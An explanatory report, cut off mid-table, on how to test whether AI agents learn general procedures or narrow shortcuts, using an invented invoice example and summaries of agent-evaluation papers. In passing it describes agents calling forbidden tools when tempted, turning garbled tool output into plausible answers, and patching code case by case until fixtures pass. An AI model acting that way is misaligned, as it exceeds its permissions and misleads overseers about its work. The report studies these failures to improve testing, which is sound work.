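# What evidence shows that AI agents learn general procedures rather than narrow shortcuts

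## What counts as a procedure, a shortcut and learning in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts in several steps through tools, code or a user interface and sees the results as it goes. Agents repair software, fill in web forms and work through long searches. Many research papers report that an agent has learned a skill, a workflow or a tool on one task and can now use it on others. Such a claim also covers tasks beyond those tested. Whether the test results apply to those tasks depends on where the agent stores what it learned, and on whether it learned a general procedure or a shortcut that happened to work.

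### The model and its harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into action. The harness supplies prompts, tools and memory, and runs the loop in which the model acts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. On one pass through the loop, the harness builds a prompt from the instructions, the task and the record of what has happened so far. The model might reply with a request to open a file. The harness then opens the file, adds its contents to the record and calls the model again.

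According to Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, a system needs four things to count as an agent harness. It must have a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself, and some management of the context, meaning the text the model can read at one time. It also needs at least one control, such as a spending limit or an automatic check, that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. The term can be confusing because in software testing and AI benchmarks, "harness" has an older meaning, a program that runs a system against a set of tasks and records the score. Macedo separates the two by timing, since an agent harness controls the work as it happens and an evaluation harness measures it from outside.

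An agent can improve through a change to either its model or its harness. Its scores may rise because a company swapped in a newer model or an engineer rewrote the prompt, but the agent has learned something only if the change came from its own experience on tasks.

### Where an agent keeps what it learns

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) notes that a language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. An agent therefore has to store what it learns, and the paper defines learning as writing to long-term memory. An agent can store procedures in three main places: the model's weights, a store of text, and a library of code.

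The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Developers can train the model on the agent's successful attempts, and it can then use what it learned without looking anything up. However, nobody can read the procedure from the weights. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) makes this point about fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and adds that knowledge acquired this way tends to be brittle.

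Stored text doesn't change the model's weights. The agent writes notes after a task (a plan that worked, a fact about the website, a warning about a mistake), and the harness adds the relevant ones to the prompt when a similar task comes up. The model must then work out how to use them. A code library holds programs that the agent wrote earlier and can call by name, so it can run a sequence of ten steps as a single action.

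*Metis* (2026) classifies an entry as text or code by how the agent uses it, regardless of its form. A Python snippet that the harness pastes into the prompt counts as text, because the model reads it and reasons about it. The same snippet counts as code once the agent can call it as a tool. The paper makes this distinction because an error in a called program spreads to every result, whereas a poor note leads at worst to an ignored suggestion. That seems to understate the risk of text, since a model can also follow a bad note exactly. But the difference in mechanism still affects what a test has to look for, because a stored program fixes the behaviour, while the effect of a note also depends on the model that reads it.

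Many systems store what they learn in more than one place. Of the thirteen methods that *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies, including its own, six change only external memory, two change only the weights, and five change both. Systems that change both are awkward to test. An experimenter can easily delete an entry from a text store or code library and run the same model without it, but can test lessons in the weights only by comparing the model with an earlier copy.

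### How agent papers came to speak of skills

In agent research, a skill is a procedure, stored as text or code, that an agent can load or call in a later task, and a skill library is the collection from which the agent retrieves skills. Such ideas are much older than language models. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces them to psychological models of human know-how and to "options" in reinforcement learning, which are multi-step routines that a learning system can select as if they were single actions.

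An early example of a language-model agent is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which plays the building game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the agent's current position and possessions, then wrote a program to carry it out. The game ran the program and returned messages, for instance that two more planks were needed, along with any error from the code interpreter. GPT-4 used this feedback to revise the program. A separate GPT-4 call judged from the state of the game whether the agent had completed the task. Voyager stored the program in its library if the task was complete, and moved on to another task if it was still incomplete after four rounds of revision.

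The harness indexed each program by an embedding of its description. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. For a new task, the harness looked up the five closest programs and showed them to GPT-4, which could use them to build a longer program.

Wang and colleagues describe the stored programs as "reusable, interpretable, and generalizable to novel tasks". They prompt GPT-4 to make each function generic and reusable, but the check before storage covers only one task in one state of the game, so a program that works only there will pass. The paper also tests the library on unseen tasks in a new world, which can provide evidence of generalization that passing the check cannot.

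The vocabulary of skills caught on. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviewed 124 papers on changing skill libraries and their surroundings, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026. Definitions have also become more formal. Jiang and colleagues require a skill to have four parts: a condition that determines when it applies, a policy that selects the actions, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which an agent or program can call it. A skill can have all four even if its policy is wrong for most of the cases to which it supposedly applies, so calling something a skill doesn't establish that it is a general procedure.

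### Procedures, shortcuts and an invoice

A procedure is a rule for acting that gives the right result across a stated range of cases because it responds to the features that determine that result. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right result on the cases seen because it relies on a regularity that may not hold in the rest of that range.

An invented example makes the difference concrete. An agent in an accounts department must approve an invoice if its total, converted to the currency of the purchase order, is at most 2% above the order, and must reject it otherwise. The agent writes a script for the job and stores it as a skill. Consider three scripts it might have written:

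- Script P applies the rule as it stands, with the currency conversion.
- Script S approves everything from supplier A and rejects everything else.
- Script C applies the 2% rule to the bare numbers and never converts currency.

The department has 20 fixtures, which are fixed inputs with expected results for testing a program or skill. The 20 invoices and the orders are all in euros. Ten invoices come from supplier A, and all ten happen to be within the limit. The other ten come from other suppliers and exceed it. P, S and C each give the expected answer for all 20 fixtures.

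Script S is a shortcut because nothing about the task makes a supplier's name a reason for approval. Whether script C is a shortcut depends on the range of the claim. If the claim is that the skill checks invoices in euros against orders in euros, C is a procedure, because it responds to exactly the features that determine the correct answer, and currency conversion would change nothing. C is a shortcut if the claim covers invoices in general, because it relies on every fixture happening to be in one currency. If a paper reports a learned procedure without naming the range, no test can refute its claim.

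The idea of a shortcut comes from work on neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account. Its toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it can only guess when the shapes appear in other corners, because it learned their location. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.

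Geirhos and colleagues sort rules by which cases they fit. Some rules fit the training cases. Some of those also fit new test cases from the same source, called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Fewer still fit cases that differ systematically from the training cases, called out-of-distribution, or o.o.d. Shortcuts pass an i.i.d. test but fail an o.o.d. one. The usual practice of shuffling a dataset and setting part of it aside produces an i.i.d. test, so the accidental regularity appears in both the training and test cases. If the accounts department drew 200 more invoices from the same month and suppliers, and supplier A was still the only careful one, script S would get all 200 right.

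The paper is about networks that learn from many labelled examples, but an agent doesn't produce its script that way. GPT-4 or a successor was trained on a lot of text about currencies before it was given any fixtures, and it may write P simply because it understands the instruction. Still, a script maps an invoice to a verdict much as a classifier maps a picture to a label, and for both we can ask which rules we can distinguish with a given set of cases.

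Geirhos and colleagues also say that a good o.o.d. test needs a clear shift, a well-defined right answer after the shift, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. The need for a right answer is easy to overlook with agents. If someone tests the invoice skill on dollar invoices without supplying an exchange rate, P and C both fail, so the test can't distinguish them. Difficulty makes sense as a requirement for a public benchmark, but an easy test is enough to judge one skill if the suspected shortcut would fail it.

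### Why a passed test can leave the odds where they were

Suppose an auditor cannot see the script and wants to know whether it is P or S. Bayes' rule states how a test result should move the odds:

odds of P against S after the result = odds before × Pr(result if P) ÷ Pr(result if S)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Both scripts are certain to pass the 20 fixtures, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1 and the odds don't change. An auditor who started at three to one in favour of P stays there. Adding 200 more invoices of the same pattern would not change the odds either, because each one multiplies them by one.

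Auditors can choose different starting odds. One may reason that a capable model knows how invoices work and strongly favor P. Another may follow Geirhos and colleagues, who adapt a maxim from animal psychology to recommend against crediting a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut explains the result well enough. The 20 fixtures give neither auditor a reason to change their odds, so the two can disagree about the invoice skill indefinitely.

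A test could use ten euro invoices, five of which should be approved, from suppliers that don't appear in the fixtures. P would judge all ten correctly, but S would reject them all and be right about only five. A single score of ten out of ten would therefore rule out S.

Agents behave less consistently than scripts, particularly when a skill is a text that the model interprets afresh each time, so the calculation should allow for errors. If an agent following either rule slips on 5% of invoices, independently of one another, it passes all 20 fixtures with a probability of about 0.36 under either rule, and the likelihood ratio is still 1. On the ten new invoices, an agent that follows S can score ten only if it slips on all five that deserve approval. A perfect score therefore multiplies the odds in favour of P by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 for each of those five, or by 19⁵, about 2.5 million, in total.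 The five invoices that deserve rejection don't change these odds, because P and S agree on them. They are included to detect a different shortcut, a script that blocks the suppliers with bad invoices in the fixtures and approves everybody else. That script also passes all 20 fixtures, but it would wrongly approve these five.

Script C gets ten out of ten, as P does, because every invoice is in euros. To expose C, a test needs invoices on which the two rules give different answers, and a foreign currency alone does not guarantee that. For an order of 1,000 euros at a rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro, the true limit is 1,020 euros, or 1,122 dollars, but C compares the number on the invoice with 1,020 whatever the currency. The scripts therefore give different answers only for dollar invoices above 1,020 and up to 1,122. Both approve smaller invoices and reject larger ones. C would fail on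 all ten invoices if each were from supplier A for 1,100 dollars, but S would still pass.

| Test | Script P | Script S | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fixtures, all in euros | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 10 euro invoices from new suppliers, 5 deserving approval | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 invoices from supplier A for 1,100 dollars against orders of 1,000 euros | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

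Ruling out a shortcut requires a test that the shortcut would fail, however many other tests the agent passes. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has built a general account of evidence on this idea. As *Confirming the Null* (2024) restates her definition, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and if the experiment would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. The 20 fixtures meet the first condition for P but not the second, because they don't distinguish P from S or C. *Position* (2024), a position paper on claims about artificial general intelligence, describes neglecting the second condition as a form of confirmation bias, in which researchers consider how likely an output is if their claim is true but forget to consider how likely it is if the claim is false.

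No finite set of tests can rule out every shortcut. *Confirming the Null* grants that for any theory one can construct another that agrees with it about a given experiment and disagrees elsewhere. Read strictly, the demand for severity would then be impossible to meet. Evidence for a procedure is therefore always evidence against particular rivals, and a researcher should say which ones. This is also a reason to vary supplier, currency, amount and date independently of each other, since that breaks many accidental regularities at once, including some that nobody had thought of.

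An auditor could also read the script. This works for a dozen lines of code, and the name of supplier A in script S would quickly reveal the shortcut. It works less well for a program of several thousand lines, or for a written note whose effect depends on the model reading it. If what the agent learned is stored in weights, there is no script to read.

### Five levels of claim

"The agent has learned to check invoices" can mean several things, which differ in how much they imply about the agent's performance on new cases. Most claims in agent papers fall into one of five levels.

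1. **The output is well formed and runs.** The script starts, finishes and returns "approve" or "reject" in the field where the accounting system expects it. P, S and C all manage this, and so would a script that approves everything.
2. **It solves the cases it was built on.** The script gives the expected answer on the 20 fixtures. Approving everything no longer works, but S and C are still in the running.
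3. **It solves new cases from the same source.** These are fresh invoices from the same suppliers in the same period, the i.i.d. test of machine learning. A script that had merely memorised the 20 invoice numbers fails here. S keeps passing as long as supplier A stays the only careful one.
4. **It solves cases whose surface changed while the required procedure did not.** The invoices come from new suppliers, or the field "total" now has the name "amount due". S fails on the new suppliers. C does not.
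5. **It solves longer, recombined or unfamiliar cases.** A dollar invoice against a euro order belongs here, because it calls for a step that no fixture needed. So does a set of three partial invoices that the agent must add up before it compares them with one order, or a purchasing system that the agent has never operated. C fails on the dollar invoice.

The levels rank claims by how broadly they apply, and a skill can fail at a given level even when its main rule is not a shortcut. Script P contains the correct rule, but if it finds the amount by looking for a field named "total", it breaks when someone renames the field. Whether that counts against P depends on the stated range. An agent that can read the error message and repair the script can succeed where the script alone would fail, so test reports should also state whether a result applies to the stored skill or to the agent using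 it.

A test task is held out if it played no part in building, choosing or tuning the thing under test. Held-out tasks can be at level 3, 4 or 5, so the label doesn't show how far the tasks differ from the ones the agent practised on. A task can also stop being held out. If the accounts department sees S fail on the ten invoices from new suppliers, and the agent then revises the script until it passes them, those ten have become fixtures, and passing them again supports a claim at level 2.

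## Schema validity and route coverage

Agent papers often report that a learned tool returns output in the right format, or that a system has found or tried most of the routes through a website or workflow. Both measurements are easy to automate because they concern structure and don't require the correct result of the task. For the same reason, they provide only limited evidence about whether the agent has learned a general procedure.

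### What a schema checks

A schema is a machine-readable description of the format data must have. For the invoice script, it might require an invoice number made of digits and a decision that is either "approve" or "reject". Output is schema-valid if it has the required fields, with the right types and allowed values. Tools usually have a schema for their inputs too, so the harness can reject a malformed call before the tool runs.

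A stricter schema could allow only positive amounts, for example. But the right decision on an invoice depends on the purchase order and the exchange rate, which a format check doesn't use.

Constrained decoding can guarantee valid output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding software sets the probability to zero for any token that could not lead to valid output. In the decision field, for example, the model can only write "approve" or "reject". The finished output is valid whatever the model has learned, provided that the software enforces the whole schema and the output isn't cut short. Even an untrained model would pass the format check, though its decisions would be arbitrary.

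Scripts P, S and C all pass the format check too, so validity can't be used to distinguish them and supports only a level 1 claim.

### Valid programs that fail in use

A similar check for programs tests whether their code parses or builds. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report how many programs passed this check and how many then worked. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the requests and written skills for 87 tasks and asked it to turn each skill into programs before anyone had carried out the task. With up to three attempts per task, the model produced programs that passed the syntax and build checks for 85 of the 87 tasks.

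An agent then used the programs on 87 tasks, three of which ran out of time. On 32 of the other 84, a program failed visibly, for instance with an exception or a missing dependency. On another 10, a program returned a wrong answer without raising an error. About 98% of the compilations had passed the formal checks, but the agent encountered a faulty program on half of these 84 tasks. The researchers identified the failures by reading the record of each run, so the count depends partly on their judgement.

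The visible failures did less harm than the silent ones, because the model could read the error message and fall back on the original skill. The agent scored zero on nine of the ten tasks with a silent error. Across all 84 tasks, the average score fell only from 0.517 when the agent used the skills directly to 0.459 when it used the programs. Scores rose on 10 tasks and fell on 12, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent can therefore score fairly well even when its set of stored programs is poor.

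### How WALT builds and checks its tools

Some systems also run a new tool on test inputs before the agent may use it. One is WALT, short for "Web Agents that Learn Tools", which Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *WALT*, built at Salesforce. It makes tools out of functions that a website already offers, such as search, filters and comment forms. An agent first explores the site and lists the functions that seem worth turning into tools. WALT then takes each one through four steps:

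1. **Demonstration.** A browser agent performs the function, for example by trying a search with its filters and sort options. The software records each action and several ways of finding the same button or field again.
2. **Generation.** A second agent turns the recording into a script. Most steps are fixed actions such as opening a page, clicking or extracting text, but the script can call a language model where a page is hard to predict.
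3. **Replacement of clicks.** Many sites put the search term and sort order in the page's address. Where that is so, the agent replaces a series of clicks with one constructed URL. It also writes an input schema, which might list the options in a dropdown menu as the allowed values.
4. **Validation.** A new browser agent runs the tool on test inputs. If a test fails, the second agent gets a report and revises the script or the schema. WALT only releases tools that pass within a fixed number of attempts.

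Prabhu and colleagues express the aim as a sum to minimise:

FailRate(u, I) + StepCount(u) + AgenticRatio(u)

Here u is the tool and I is the set of test inputs. FailRate is the share of tests that fail, StepCount is the number of basic operations, and AgenticRatio is the share of steps that need a language model.

Taken literally, the sum gives correctness too little weight. A one-step tool that fails every test scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, while a three-step tool that passes every test without using a language model gets a worse score of 0 + 3 + 0 = 3. Validation would block the first tool, so the formula is best read as a list of three things to reduce.

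None of the three terms depends on inputs outside the test set. The agent that writes the tool also generates the test inputs, and WALT can update both after a failure. The paper calls the inputs pre-vetted, but they are fixtures, as in the invoice example, and passing them supports level 2.

The benchmark results are stronger evidence because they come from separate tasks. WALT completed 52.9% of the 910 tasks on VisualWebArena, which has three simulated websites, and 50.1% of the 812 on WebArena. The best earlier systems in the comparison completed 50.2% and 40.4%, and humans 88.7% and 78.2%. However, WALT builds its tools separately for each website, and the agent used them on the same websites. The scores are evidence that the tools work for new tasks on a familiar site, which is level 3, but they can't show what the agent would do on a site it had never explored.

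Prabhu and colleagues also evaluated the tools on VisualWebArena's classified-ads site. Nearly every tool call succeeded, and the agent called the search tool 262 times, but it completed only 64.1% of the 234 tasks. One task it failed was to find the most expensive boat pictured on water, give it five stars and leave a comment. The agent found expensive boats but couldn't reliably submit the rating.

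An agent can therefore fail a third of its tasks even when a tool works almost every time. On the same site, an agent running on GPT-5-mini completed 57.5% of the tasks without tools and 61.5% with them, a difference of about nine tasks. This comparison does not test whether the tools help other models.

### Workflows compiled from recorded runs

*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) starts instead from logs of whole tasks. It groups the logs of similar requests and turns each group into a workflow of mostly fixed steps. A log shows the order of the calls but not the reason for it. Call B may come after call A because it needs A's result, or the agent may just have made the calls in that order. TraceCompiler makes B wait for A only if B uses a value that must have come from A. If the value has another plausible source, TraceCompiler marks the link as suspected and leaves the order open.

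El Yadouni and Li compiled logs from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine applications, into a workflow. In three of the logs, an agent requested money through the payment app Venmo, making 34 calls in total. About half of these only looked up documentation, and others repeated a login that had failed. The compiled workflow needs 11 calls for the same three requests if the user is already logged in. That count excludes the work of compiling, so El Yadouni and Li don't claim an overall saving.

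To check that the shorter workflow still did the job, El Yadouni and Li held out each of the three requests in turn. The workflow could find the recipient only by methods that appeared in the other two logs. AppWorld applies seven tests to the state of the apps after each request, and the workflow passed seven, one and seven of them. The total of 15 out of 21 comes from only three attempts, two of which succeeded. In the failed attempt, the recipient appeared only in the phone's contacts, but the other two logs had used Venmo's friend list, so the workflow passed one test but stopped without sending a request.

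The score also reflects work the compiler didn't do. El Yadouni and Li had no software to run the compiled workflow, so they translated it into calls by hand and wrote rules to extract the details from each request. Their result is a small piece of level 3 evidence about a partly handmade system.

TraceCompiler refused to compile a second kind of request, which involved a to-do list and a Spotify playlist. The logs didn't show whether the agent had added songs to the playlist or removed them. A workflow that adds songs and one that removes them could both satisfy the same schema, so a format check couldn't have distinguished them. Refusing seems right here, but the paper doesn't report how often the compiler refuses across AppWorld's 56 recurring scenarios.

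El Yadouni and Li also didn't evaluate the router, which decides whether a new request matches a stored workflow. A bad match could trigger a money-request workflow that has no errors itself when the user wanted something else.

The paper's precision of 0.993, the share of proposed links between calls that are correct, should be read with care. AppWorld's logs hide login tokens, the temporary codes that an app issues at login and requires for later calls. To recover them, El Yadouni and Li replayed the logs in the simulator and filled each gap with a real token, preferably one from the same app's login. The rule under test also uses the same app's login, linking each token to the most recent one. It proposed 550 links, and 546 matched the replay.

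But the rule and the answer key share an assumption about where tokens come from. If that assumption were wrong, both could make the same mistake and still agree. El Yadouni and Li therefore call the result a self-consistency check and withdraw an earlier description of the key as independent. They suggest that a better test would withhold or swap each token and check whether the simulator still accepts the call.

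They also tested a simple version of the rule on T1, a set of artificial travel dialogues with its own reference plans. This version's precision was 0.928, compared with 0.584 for a method that links each call to the one before it. Most of that precision came from choosing the most recent call among the possible sources, since choosing randomly among them scored 0.403. Choosing the most recent call may itself be a shortcut that suits dialogues written from templates.

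### Routes found on a website

Route coverage is the share of known paths through a site, interface or workflow that a system has found or exercised. Papers also use "coverage" more loosely, and a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what total it is based on.

Unbrowse finds routes on websites by recording the requests that a web page sends to its own server. It stores these requests so that other agents can call the server directly. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) reports that Unbrowse's shared index holds about 10,000 endpoints (addresses at which a server accepts requests) on more than 500 domains. Tham works for Unbrowse AI, the company behind the system. Nobody has listed all the endpoints on those sites, so we can't calculate what share of them the index covers.

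The paper's benchmark covers 94 domains, and Unbrowse answered all 94 test requests from stored routes. This resulted from the benchmark's design, since Tham and colleagues took the domains from the index and ran two warm-up rounds before measuring. The benchmark mainly measures speed, and stored routes took 950 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,404 for an automated browser. The researchers checked that both methods returned the same information, but they excluded tasks on which the browser script couldn't produce the same output.

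Their test on 20 domains outside the index gives more evidence about discovery. Unbrowse found and published routes for 18 of them. Before publishing a route, it checks only that the description has the required fields and valid schemas, without calling the live endpoint, so the 18 successes are well-formed descriptions (level 1). After publication, Unbrowse tests read-only endpoints every six hours, which can catch broken or outdated routes.

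### Parts of a workflow that tests exercise

In software testing, coverage usually means the share of a program that runs during the tests. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) apply this idea to multi-agent workflows. They represent each workflow as a graph of agents and tools. The tests should reach every agent, make every permitted tool call, probe every forbidden one, and trigger every handover between agents. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes a broader set of five measures, covering tools, decision paths, states, boundary cases and models.

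For each target, Kahani and Bagherzadeh had GPT-4.1-mini write a user request that should lead to the desired call or handover without naming the tool or agent. If running the request didn't produce the expected event in the record, the model could revise the request, up to five attempts in all. Across ten workflows, the tests triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool calls and 31 of 41 handovers. The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but only the lower figures fit its total of 403 targets.

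Most misses involved an agent several handovers away, agents with overlapping roles, or links that the test software couldn't call as ordinary tools. A developer can use a list of these misses to see which parts of a workflow remain untested. But the tools in these tests were stand-ins that recorded calls, so a tool counted as covered if the agent tried to use it. According to the paper, even full coverage doesn't guarantee correct or safe output.

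One of its experiments shows why. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made a tool return garbled data, and the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible answer. These runs passed because the test only required the agent to call the tool, give a substantial reply, and avoid crashing or revealing the raw error.

### Requests that compiled code handles

Coverage can also mean the share of an agent's work that stored code takes over. AUTO records an agent's behaviour and compiles the repeatable parts into small programs. In *AUTO*, Jaber and Jaber (2026), who work at the company that makes the system, first measured how much of the behaviour was repeatable. They recorded 560 steps, such as model calls and tool calls, and counted a step as deterministic if the same input gave exactly the same output every time without an error. By this measure, 87.1% of the steps were deterministic.

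This figure measures consistency, and an agent can be consistently wrong. Script S would score 100%. Repeatability also doesn't guarantee that AUTO can compile a step. When the agent extracted fields from text, it gave the same output every time, but AUTO couldn't compile this behaviour because its compiler didn't support structured outputs.

Jaber and Jaber then ran AUTO on a stream of 300 support tickets in which new categories appeared at three points. A guard compared the wording of each ticket with earlier ones and sent unfamiliar tickets to a language model. With a loose guard, compiled code handled 272 of the 300 tickets, or 91%. Its labels differed from the intended ones on 133 of those 272, and it labelled 32 security tickets as bugs.

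In another run, the researchers used a stricter guard and sent unfamiliar tickets to the original agent. Compiled code handled 253 tickets, and its answers matched the agent's on 96.9% of the inputs that AUTO had already recorded. Yet 53.8% of the compiled answers differed from the intended labels, because AUTO had copied the errors of an agent that covered only three of the six categories.

### Why full coverage can miss a fault

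A program that makes k yes/no decisions in sequence, with all combinations possible, has 2^k paths. Two tests can cover both branches of every decision if every answer is yes in one test and no in the other. With ten decisions, those two tests cover all 20 branches but only 2 of the 1,024 paths.

A fault can easily lie on one of the other paths. Imagine a new invoice script that must convert dollars to euros and ignore any freight charge. It stores the converted total under a new name. If there is a freight charge, it subtracts the charge from the converted total and uses the result. If there is none, it uses the original total by mistake. Four kinds of invoice are possible:

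| Invoice | Amount that the script uses | In the two-test suite? |
|---|---|---|
| Euros, no freight | Correct | Yes |
| Dollars, with freight | Correct | Yes |
| Euros, with freight | Correct | No |
| Dollars, no freight | Wrong, still in dollars | No |

The two tests cover every branch and both pass, but they miss the fault. Testing an invoice for 1,100 dollars without freight against an order of 1,000 euros would expose it, because the script, like script C, would wrongly reject the invoice.

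Testing every path would catch this fault, but it wouldn't catch script S. S only checks whether the supplier is A, so it has two paths. The 20 fixtures run each path ten times, which gives full line, branch and path coverage. Coverage measures only the code that exists, so it can't show that S lacks code for comparing amounts. A crude shortcut can even be easier to cover than the real procedure, because it has fewer paths.

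Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests find faults. As Bhardwaj explains, the tester makes small deliberate changes to a program and counts how many the tests detect. Suppose script P multiplies every total by an exchange rate, which is 1 for euros. All 20 fixtures run that line, so it counts as covered, but they all still pass if a tester deletes it, which turns P into script C. Kahani and Bagherzadeh suggest making similar changes to agent workflows, but leave this for future work.

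### What structural checks catch

Structural checks reveal faults that a good final answer can hide. Kahani and Bagherzadeh wrote requests to tempt agents into using forbidden tools, and the agents attempted the forbidden call in 23 of 248 cases, across six of the ten workflows. For example, a request for recent viral posts could lead a social-media agent to call a web search tool that it had no permission to use. A user who received a good list of posts would have had no reason to suspect this. The experiment ran once per workflow with one model, so the lack of violations in the other four workflows is weak evidence that they are safe.

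Format checks are also a minimum requirement for deployment. If the accounting system needs "approve" or "reject", a script that returns anything else is unusable whether or not it has learned the rule. A failed check can therefore be enough to rule out a script, even though passing is little evidence that the script has learned the rule.

A strict input schema can also make a silent error visible, so that the agent or a person can step in. Suppose the department requires a currency field on every invoice and the schema allows only "EUR" in it. The harness would then reject a dollar invoice before script C could misjudge it. If the orders are also in euros, the schema has limited C to the range in which it is a procedure. Script S would be as wrong as before, because its fault is unrelated to the invoice's format.

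## Passing a fixed set of test cases

A test with a known answer can show whether an agent's answer is right, which a format check can't. Papers on agents that write their own tools often report that the stored code passes all its tests. How strongly this suggests the code will work on new cases depends on how many tests there were, where they came from, and whether the agent used them to write the code.

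### The error rate behind a perfect score

Suppose a program gives the wrong result on a share p of the cases it should handle. If a tester draws n of those cases at random, the program passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

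| Cases passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A program that gets one case in eight wrong could still get a perfect score on 20 cases. After a perfect score on n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is close to 3 ÷ n if n is at least 20.

The formula holds only if the tester draws the cases at random from the whole range that the claim covers and if nobody has used those cases to write, choose or correct the program.

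If the claim is about invoices in general, the accounts department's 20 test invoices don't meet the sampling condition, because they are all in euros and the only ones that deserve approval came from supplier A. Script S, which looks only at the supplier's name, passes all 20 tests. If half of all invoices deserve approval and few of those come from supplier A, S is wrong on nearly half of all invoices, far above the supposed limit of 14%.

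Running the same test again doesn't add a case either. An agent that succeeds on five fixtures four times each has 20 successes, but the bound for new cases is still 45%. The repeated runs only show that it is consistent on those five.

### Repairing a program until it passes

Agents usually run the tests, look at the failures and revise the program, as human programmers do. This is a sensible way to write software, but it breaks the condition that nobody has used the test cases to correct the program.

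An agent could respond to each failed fixture by adding a line for that invoice number. It would need at most 20 corrections to pass all 20 fixtures, even if the script is wrong on every other invoice. Such an agent is certain to get a perfect score whatever the script's error rate, so the score can't rule out any error rate. Another agent might use the same failures to find and fix the mistake in its rule, but it would get the same score. The same problem applies to WALT's web tools, which an agent revises until they pass a set of pre-vetted inputs.

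Choosing among many programs causes a similar problem, even if the agent never learns why any of them failed. Suppose an agent writes 100 scripts that are each wrong on 20% of invoices, independently of one another. A given script has only about a 1.2% chance (0.8²⁰) of passing 20 random invoices, but there is a 69% chance that at least one of the 100 will pass. The agent would keep that script, even though it is also wrong on 20% of invoices.

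*Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes reSolve, a system that writes a skill for one task and gives it to a new copy of the agent in a clean workspace. A hidden grader then reports whether the result is completely correct. If it isn't, reSolve revises the skill and tries again, with up to twelve candidates per task. The agent never sees the hidden tests, but the search stops when a candidate passes them, and the final score comes from the same tasks and grader.

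The researchers ran 86 tasks three times each, for 258 trials. The agent fully solved 148 trials with skills written by people and 169 with skills from reSolve. The paper's main result is 188, which counts whichever set of skills did better on each task. This choice accounts for 19 of the 40 additional trials solved compared with the human-written skills.

Picking the better result raises the score even when neither skill is better. If two skills each succeed half the time, the better of two sets of three trials averages 1.97 successes instead of 1.5. Some of the 19 may still be real gains. For example, the search produced no skill for nine tasks, so falling back on a human-written one makes sense. Running new trials after the choice would separate real gains from luck.

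### Skills that agents reuse on the same task

Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoClawBench*, tested whether agents can learn reusable skills from their own runs. Their benchmark has 100 tasks with 502 sub-problems, such as analysing logs, processing invoices and moving configuration files to a new format. A task typically contains five to ten similar sub-problems, so a general procedure could save work. The researchers compared three conditions:

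- In the baseline, the agent does the task without writing any skills.
- In PreSkill, the agent reads the task and writes skills for it, then a fresh run does the task with those skills.
- In PostSkill, the agent first does the task without skills. It then writes skills from a summary of that run, and a fresh run does the task again with them.

The second PostSkill run uses the same task and fixtures as the first. The summary also includes the first run's grade and the grading criteria, so a skill might contain details that only help with those files or that grader. Peng and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the skills generalize to new tasks, users or domains.

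The experiment used five models in two harnesses, OpenClaw and nanobot. Baseline scores are average percentages over the 100 tasks and one simple check of the setup. The next two columns give the change from the baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Baseline | Change with PreSkill | Change with PostSkill | Skills created (PreSkill / PostSkill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 18.63 | −0.56 | −17.49 | 22 / 0 |
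| GPT-5.4 | nanobot | 96.13 | +0.60 | +0.04 | 101 / 100 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw | 19.11 | +0.31 | +0.25 | 22 / 20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | nanobot | 88.71 | −1.30 | +1.06 | 100 / 82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw | 19.99 | −4.93 | −19.99 | 21 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | nanobot | 77.77 | −72.97 | −76.78 | 27 / 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | OpenClaw | 18.88 | −1.88 | +0.22 | 26 / 20 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | nanobot | 90.97 | +1.93 | +3.53 | 99 / 99 |
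| Qwen3.6-Plus | OpenClaw | 19.16 | −1.78 | −0.04 | 21 / 22 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | nanobot | 56.45 | +3.45 | −2.12 | 70 / 39 |

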